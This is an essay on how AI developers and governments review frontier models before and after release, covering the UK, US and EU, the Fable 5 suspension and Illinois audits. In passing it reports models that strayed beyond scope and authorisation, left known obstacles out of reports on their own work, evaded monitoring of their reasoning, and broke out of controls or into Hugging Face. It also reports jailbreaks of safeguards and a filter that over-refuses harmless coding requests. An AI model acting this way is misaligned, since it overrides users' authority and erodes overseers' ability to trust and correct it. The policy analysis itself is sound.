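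AISI again switched off the cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Switching them off is the right way to find out whether a model belongs at Critical. But OpenAI released both models on the grounds that their safeguards work, which these tests did not examine. OpenAI reports that outsiders have also tested Astra for jailbreaks, and the public learns the results mainly through its system cards.

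AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. If the testers had found something alarming, there would have been only four days after testing ended to deal with it before the release, and OpenAI would still have made the decision.

### Restraint under commercial pressure

OpenAI has given up sales for safety at least once. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company did so because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems after security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

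These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race with Anthropic, which suggests that its safety policy is more than publicity. They also show how much depends on the company's own standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the system card, quotes its finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting on its work was one of the two faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1.

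The two findings may concern different faults, and GPT-6.2 may still be better than the shelved model. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse could have asked OpenAI to show this before release. The card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It added that OpenAI had adjusted the new models' refusals after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting these problems, but doubts that its monitoring will remain useful for long if the trend continues.

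OpenAI has a financial interest in the answer. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Every applicant that Daybreak turns away is a lost customer for that business. A Critical rating may even help sales, since security teams want the model that finds the most flaws. Anthropic has similar incentives, because it sells access to Mythos and was about to list its shares when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

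None of this shows that revenue changed any particular safety decision. Companies also have a strong interest in avoiding a disaster that people could trace to their model, though cyberattacks may be hard to trace.

In late September OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before frontier training runs. This would move the main check earlier, where it belongs for models that can attack other systems while still in training. But a safety case is much harder to make well before training than before release, because the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do and can't yet test the finished model. OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be Critical only a few days after getting new test results, which suggests that such predictions would need wide margins.

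A developer could deal with this by agreeing in advance to stop the training run for tests at fixed points. Each safety case would then cover training only up to the next stop. Someone outside the company would still need the authority to reject the safety case, when the developer has already paid for the computing power and each week of delay helps its competitors.

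## US federal review of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI. It restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. For a few weeks, outsiders could stop a release, a decision that the companies' own schemes leave to the companies. But officials had published no criteria for stopping one, and their legal power to do so is doubtful.

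### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the restrictions on Fable 5. It invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release, and section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to work out how. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) describes four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
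2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
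4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access to help them secure critical infrastructure.

Developers may decline to take part. Section 3 also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Under a later clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge the NSA's decision.

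The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum gap between that release and the public one. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The UK's AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so 30 days is enough to run existing tests, but it is too short to build a hard new one like the simulated network that took AISI five months.

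*Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet them. They can ask, but they can't plan a model around criteria they haven't seen. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, adds that dangerous models could go unexamined if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

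The order is incomplete as a form of conditional permission. The government examines a model before release, but the order doesn't provide for another examination after an update or a jailbreak. It lists no safeguards that a covered model must have and no consequence if they fail. It also covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

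The order does more for defenders. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This could help the hospitals in the Sieve example, which had nobody to repair the flaws they found. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it.

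### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 for vetted defenders on 9 June. The government then learned that researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

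The order formally applied only to foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls for that purpose. Whether or not they did, a condition works like a ban when the permission holder can't check whether it is met. A pharmacist can check the result of a pregnancy test, but Anthropic had no comparable way to check the citizenship of every Fable 5 user.

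The order was also broader than the reported fault. The researchers had bypassed the filters on Fable 5, but the main protection for Mythos 5 was user vetting. Vetted defenders still lost access to Mythos 5. A narrower order could have suspended only the public model and let them keep Mythos 5, as in the Sieve example.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members, including federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

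Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for it, but said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept its influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the formal restriction ended.

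### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and states that the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

The new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". If a jailbreak gets only slightly past the filter, the user should still reach nothing more dangerous than those requests.

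Anthropic gave no figure for the extra refusals, but they can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. If the classifier catches 99 of those and also flags 1% of the harmless requests, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it stops.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department needed to suspend the model. The researchers may have reached that view only during the suspension, or the officials who ordered it may have had other reasons.

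Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out what the government got in return in his letter lifting the controls. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
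- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

These commitments are vague. The quoted passage contains no test, deadline or penalty, and it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to work diligently. They still matter because the second covers models Anthropic hasn't built yet, and because the government had just shown what it could do if it was dissatisfied.

Anthropic's promises are more specific. It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and it will assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will also report significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them. This comes closer to recurring review than anything in the executive order, because each significant jailbreak should lead to a new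 outside test. But Anthropic decides which models and jailbreaks count as significant, and it made the promises voluntarily.

### Two accounts of why it happened

Anthropic argues that the suspension addressed very little danger. It tested other models, including much less capable ones, and found that they could reproduce the results in the researchers' report. It considers the work routine for network defenders. The Atlantic Council reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

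The government published no evidence about a specific threat, so its account comes from short statements and anonymous officials. It cited national security and the fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to the Atlantic Council, one senior official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Another told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Transformer, that official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

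Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic was asking whether this particular bypass gave attackers anything new. The official who spoke to Axios was worried about what attackers could do with such a model while government systems were still weak. Fixing any one jailbreak would not remove that worry.

The reason for the controls matters because it determines what the company must do to get its permission back. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak with a better filter, but if the problem was the state of the government's defences, it could only wait. The controls ended once Anthropic had a new filter, at about the time the official had expected the defences to be ready, so the outcome fits both explanations. California's DMV, by contrast, told Waymo what its cars must be able to do before they can return to the freeways.

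If the aim was to give defenders more time, withholding Mythos 5 from them for two weeks was probably counterproductive, because they could have used the model during those weeks to find and fix flaws.

A third explanation is political. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The two were still in court over the label. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the suspension. But since the government gave no detailed reasons, outsiders have no good way to rule it out, and Transformer considers this one of the order's main faults.

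### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5. OpenAI had planned an open launch but instead began with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes this statement, as well as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request.

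OpenAI's wording does not make clear who chose the customers, because a company can share a list of names without asking for approval. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, describes the customers as entities that the federal government had vetted. The Indian Express reports that Altman said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers. The government therefore appears to have approved access customer by customer.

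On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

Restricting the model before general release was less disruptive because no business lost a service it had already built into its products. It also gave the government time to raise concerns before the public could use the model. But officials have not explained publicly what they checked in those 13 days or what would have made them refuse. It is also unclear whether the first customers used their early access to fix anything.

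OpenAI agreed to wait without a formal order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it did so because it had seen Anthropic receive an order two weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Two cases don't prove a rule, but any developer would notice that only the company that resisted received an order.

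| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | NSA designation under a classified threshold | A reported way round the safeguards | A government request after OpenAI described its plans |
| What is permitted, and for whom? | Early access for jointly chosen partners | Fable 5 for everyone; Mythos 5 for approved US organisations | First a small approved group, then everyone |
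| Which safeguards apply at which stage? | None specified | A new classifier at general release; government approval of Mythos 5 users | No conditions made public |
| Who reviews? | The NSA with other agencies | The Commerce Department, including CAISI | The federal government; agency not made public |
| How often? | Before release | No fixed interval; new tests after significant jailbreaks | Apparently before release only |
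| What happens when a safeguard fails? | No procedure | Immediate suspension, with no public rule for when | No procedure made public |

### The framework that remains secret

The executive order was supposed to replace such improvised decisions with a regular process. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with industry staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House had no plans to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details.

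The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There has been no sign of publication since. The White House Accord is a separate, voluntary pact. Its signatories agreed on 3 December when to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

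Conner lists several open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a week before its release in November, which suggests a partial answer to the last question. If OpenAI takes part in the framework, the rules evidently allow at least some foreign testing.

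The secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have read the framework, because they can design their tests and release schedules to fit it while newcomers have to guess. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published. Developers of open-weight models arguably have the greatest need to see it, because they can't withdraw a model if the government objects after release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders will not learn what the criteria are, who the trusted partners are, or even which companies the government invited.

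There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. Developers could train their models on published tests, and the results would then mean little. OpenAI had this concern about a public hacking test and built a new one for Astra. Publishing detailed tests might also reveal which systems the NSA considers vulnerable. But these reasons don't apply to deadlines, the choice of partners or the means of contesting a decision.

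Export rules have long published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI, with a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review and classified tests for measuring them. A public AI threshold would have to be vaguer, because hacking ability, unlike key length, is not a number that anyone can check. It could still be useful, as OpenAI's published conditions for a Critical model are.

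The same agencies do publish some guidance. In October, the NSA and two civilian agencies, NIST and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

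### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The executive order states that it creates no mandatory licence, but critics call the system "de facto licensing" because developers now seem to need the government's consent.

The best argument for the government's action is that it worked quickly. It took a worldwide service offline the same evening, although Congress had passed no law on dangerous AI models. Passing one would have taken months or years. Even with a detailed rulebook, the California DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. Within three weeks the government had also obtained a new filter and commitments to provide early access to future models and report misuse.

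Many critics accept the purpose of the review. Transformer agrees that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears. De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of dangerously expanding its power, concedes that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate.

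Speed is valuable only if the order removes a real danger, which is much less certain. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers could get the same help from several other models that stayed on the market throughout.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, made an early and influential case against the system on 26 June in the Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*. The essay carries a note that it is not OpenAI's official or unofficial view. Ball thinks the danger from frontier models is real and that many in the administration had ignored it for too long. He objected that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Because the officials had no safety standard for a model as capable as Mythos, he expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had one.

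That prediction was wrong. The government let Fable 5 return four days later and cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before it had completed the framework. But the approvals support his main complaint. If officials could approve both models without a finished standard, approval must have depended largely on negotiation, and the next developer can't learn much from the result.

Ball also explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces what they can recover. The industry's new data centres depend on selling to the whole world, and sales to perhaps 100 approved American companies could not pay for them. He argues that delay can also slow safety work, because developers need large numbers of real users to learn which refusals are unnecessary. This last argument is weaker for the most dangerous requests,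 where learning from mistakes is too dangerous.

His deeper worry is that restricted access concentrates power, because the first approved users will tend to be large companies and the government itself. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but an outsider could not easily detect it because there are no published criteria for trusted partners.

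### Was the order legal?

Export controls restrict what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify a single company of a new licence requirement for a certain kind of transaction. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses in the letter.

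One provision the letter cited covers military-intelligence activities by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreign nationals of every country, and the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on US soil can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company has "released" it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department has previously treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

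The government could reply that users can copy part of a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules still exclude that version from this kind of export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't count as a release for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should for an AI model.

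Just Security, a legal website, had argued that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. The Commerce Department instead relied on an existing export law, though that law fits poorly. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A suspension this short can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

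Anthropic also had no clear way to contest the order before it took effect. In California, a driverless car company can at least demand a hearing after a suspension. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* notes that drug approval and vehicle safety combine published criteria with records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

### Who would do the testing

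The government would need capable staff to apply even good rules. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the center still had no permanent leader in November. Ball wrote in June that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared.

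The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so the public learned of its favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, the company it was testing. In the autumn, officials asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some critics fear this will politicise its findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention. The centre is independent of the companies either way, but a reviewer must also be able to report results that the government dislikes.

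The NSA may have much stronger technical staff, and under the executive order its director decides which models are covered. Since its work is classified, the public can't judge how well it does this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the structure of this process, in which the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

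### Proposed repairs

The Federation's first remedy is to have federally funded research centres carry out the assessments. The centres it names, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The second remedy is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

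Both changes look practical. The first would give the government a second technical opinion, but would use some of the limited time in a 30-day review. It would do less to counter political pressure, because the research centres depend on the government for most of their work. The second would make it much harder to choose partners as a favour, since a rejected hospital or utility could point to the criteria it meets.

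The Atlantic Council focuses on suspensions. It proposes published criteria for restricting a model, including the severity that separates a fixable bug from an emergency, the notice period and the means of appeal. The Commerce Department could act only on a written finding from CAISI. Congress would hear about an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

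A written finding would have forced officials to choose between their two explanations for the Fable order. The 30-day limit would not have changed anything, because the order ended after 18 days. Requiring the finding to show "broad, ongoing harm" goes too far, because the government would have to wait for attacks to begin before acting. A better test would be evidence that a safeguard has failed and that the exposed capability could cause severe harm.

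The Atlantic Council also notes that linking review to enforcement may lead companies to stop making voluntary disclosures, because those disclosures can lead to a suspension. It recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. A duty to disclose would address the problem more directly, but would require a law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Several bills would take steps in this direction.

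Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with other companies. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easy the technique is to find. On Anthropic's account, the bypass of Fable 5 would score low on the first criterion, because it added little to existing tools. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to order a fix and when to suspend a model. But if the companies write it alone, they will probably set a high cut-off for suspension, so the government should at least choose the cut-offs.

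All of these proposals need skilled testers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls them the scarcest resource, because the expertise has increasingly moved to the private sector. The government would need them for the first review and for every major update, since models keep changing.

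## Recurring outside review without a licence in the EU and the United States

The EU and three US states let developers release frontier models without asking for approval, and rely on reports and later checks. The EU and Illinois also require outsiders to test a developer's models or audit its procedures. In September 2026 six companies made a similar but voluntary promise to the White House.

The developer needs no permission, so a reviewer cannot refuse or withdraw it. A bad result protects people only if somebody else, such as a regulator, a court or the company's own board, acts on it. The EU can make a company take a model off its market. The American states can only seek fines, and the White House pact leaves every decision to the companies.

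### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and are separate from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed in 2026.

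The independent experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules, they warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will cross the computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities as well. Otherwise it would have to spread its few specialists over many models that are no longer unusually dangerous.

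The Act states the duties only briefly. A company must test its model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

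A company that follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sets out how much risk it will accept, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and when it expects to reach the next level. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a covered model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It runs light tests throughout the model's life at points it has chosen in advance, such as a date or an amount of training.
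3. It carries out a full risk assessment before release. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report with the results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The report is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can submit an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.
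5. It monitors the model after release and updates the report when something seriously weakens its reasons.

An update might be necessary if the model gains new tools, users find ways to get more out of it, or a serious incident occurs. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or the company is about to release a better one.

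These rules for updates are stricter than California's rules for driverless cars, which let a company change the driving software without new approval. They also apply when attackers have learned to get around a filter, even if the company has changed nothing.

The main weakness is that the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, by its own criteria. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, and officials may still be reading it when the public starts using the model. The company must also explain in its framework whether outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead other than through the results of outside evaluations, but it could apparently comply by answering that they cannot.

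If companies predict honestly when they will reach the next level of risk, the forecasts in the framework could help evaluators such as Britain's AISI start building harder tests before models at that level exist.

### When the EU requires outside testers

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies, summarises the Code's rule on outside testing. Qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

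The company can use the exception for comparable safety only if it can point to an earlier model whose risks were acceptable and the new model is not noticeably more capable in the relevant ways. The exception therefore suits a cheaper or slightly revised version of an existing model. It shouldn't cover a model like Astra, whose hacking ability went well beyond that of earlier models.

The exception for missing evaluators is more worrying, because a shortage of testers is unrelated to whether the model is safe. The company must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but may still find the risk acceptable. If many companies want to release models at the same time and few people can test them, those models could be released without outside review.

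When evaluators take part, the company must give them adequate access. This can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The evaluators can't veto a release, but a company that ignores a bad result would have to defend that decision in a document that the AI Office reads.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

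Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require further safeguards. Where necessary, it can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

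The Commission can fine a company for breaking the duties, refusing access to a model or ignoring a demand to restrict it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The US government had no such tool when it lifted the controls on Fable 5 in exchange for Anthropic's promise to "work diligently" with officials. But the EU procedure is likely to be slower. The Commission has to gather evidence and give reasons, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in an evening.

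An EU order also covers only the EU. If a company withdrew a dangerous hacking model from the European market but kept selling it elsewhere, an attacker in another country could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. A company might withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June, but EU law could not force it to.

In 2025, the experts who led the drafting doubted that the Commission had enough staff. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted much faster hiring and higher pay for technical specialists, as in Britain, whose AISI has recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how willing it will be to use them.

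### Who has to be audited in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document their safety procedures to asking for proof that the procedures work.

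The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue needs no audit, though it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

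The company has to manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
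- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves a large gap in the law's coverage of hacking. The law covers the risk that a model attacks a power grid on its own, but it seems not to cover the risk that a criminal directs the model step by step through the same attack, because a human is then overseeing it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI vet the customers for their hacking models mainly because people might misuse them in this way.

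### What an Illinois audit can find

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the section of the law on safety frameworks and public reports. The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, security against theft and the company's own use of its models.

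The company, not the law, sets the danger thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and the auditor then checks whether the company kept to them. An auditor can easily tell if a developer has broken a promise not to release a model until testers have failed to break its filters for 200 hours, but would struggle to show that a developer has broken a promise to apply "appropriate" filters. The audit could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

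Companies can also lower their standards openly. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development would probably have passed such an audit, as long as the company explained it on time.

Within these limits, the audit is fairly thorough. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. An outsider could hardly discover from published documents that the people who run a safety framework have no power to delay a release.

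The company has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It can require the auditor to work on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays its auditor.

Under Illinois law alone, the first audits will have little to examine, because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day in 2028 as the audits. But large developers already have to publish similar frameworks in California. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the later start for audits leaves roughly a year and a half after its passage to build up auditing expertise.

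### Who reads the result, and what it costs to fail

The auditor gives the report to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

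The state therefore normally sees no more of the audit report than the public does. The company may keep the redactions even when the agency or the attorney general asks for the report. Redacting the officials' copy is hard to justify, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests. An auditor's finding that a filter is easy to bypass is among those the company is most likely to redact from the state's copy.

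Each large developer must send the emergency management agency a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. They cover even models the developer has never released, but the developer writes them itself.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any reported deaths or injuries, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack under this law. California's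 driverless car rules are better in this respect because they also collect evidence of near misses.

A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about its safety can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with similar revenue would be about 15 times that amount, and it rises as the company grows.

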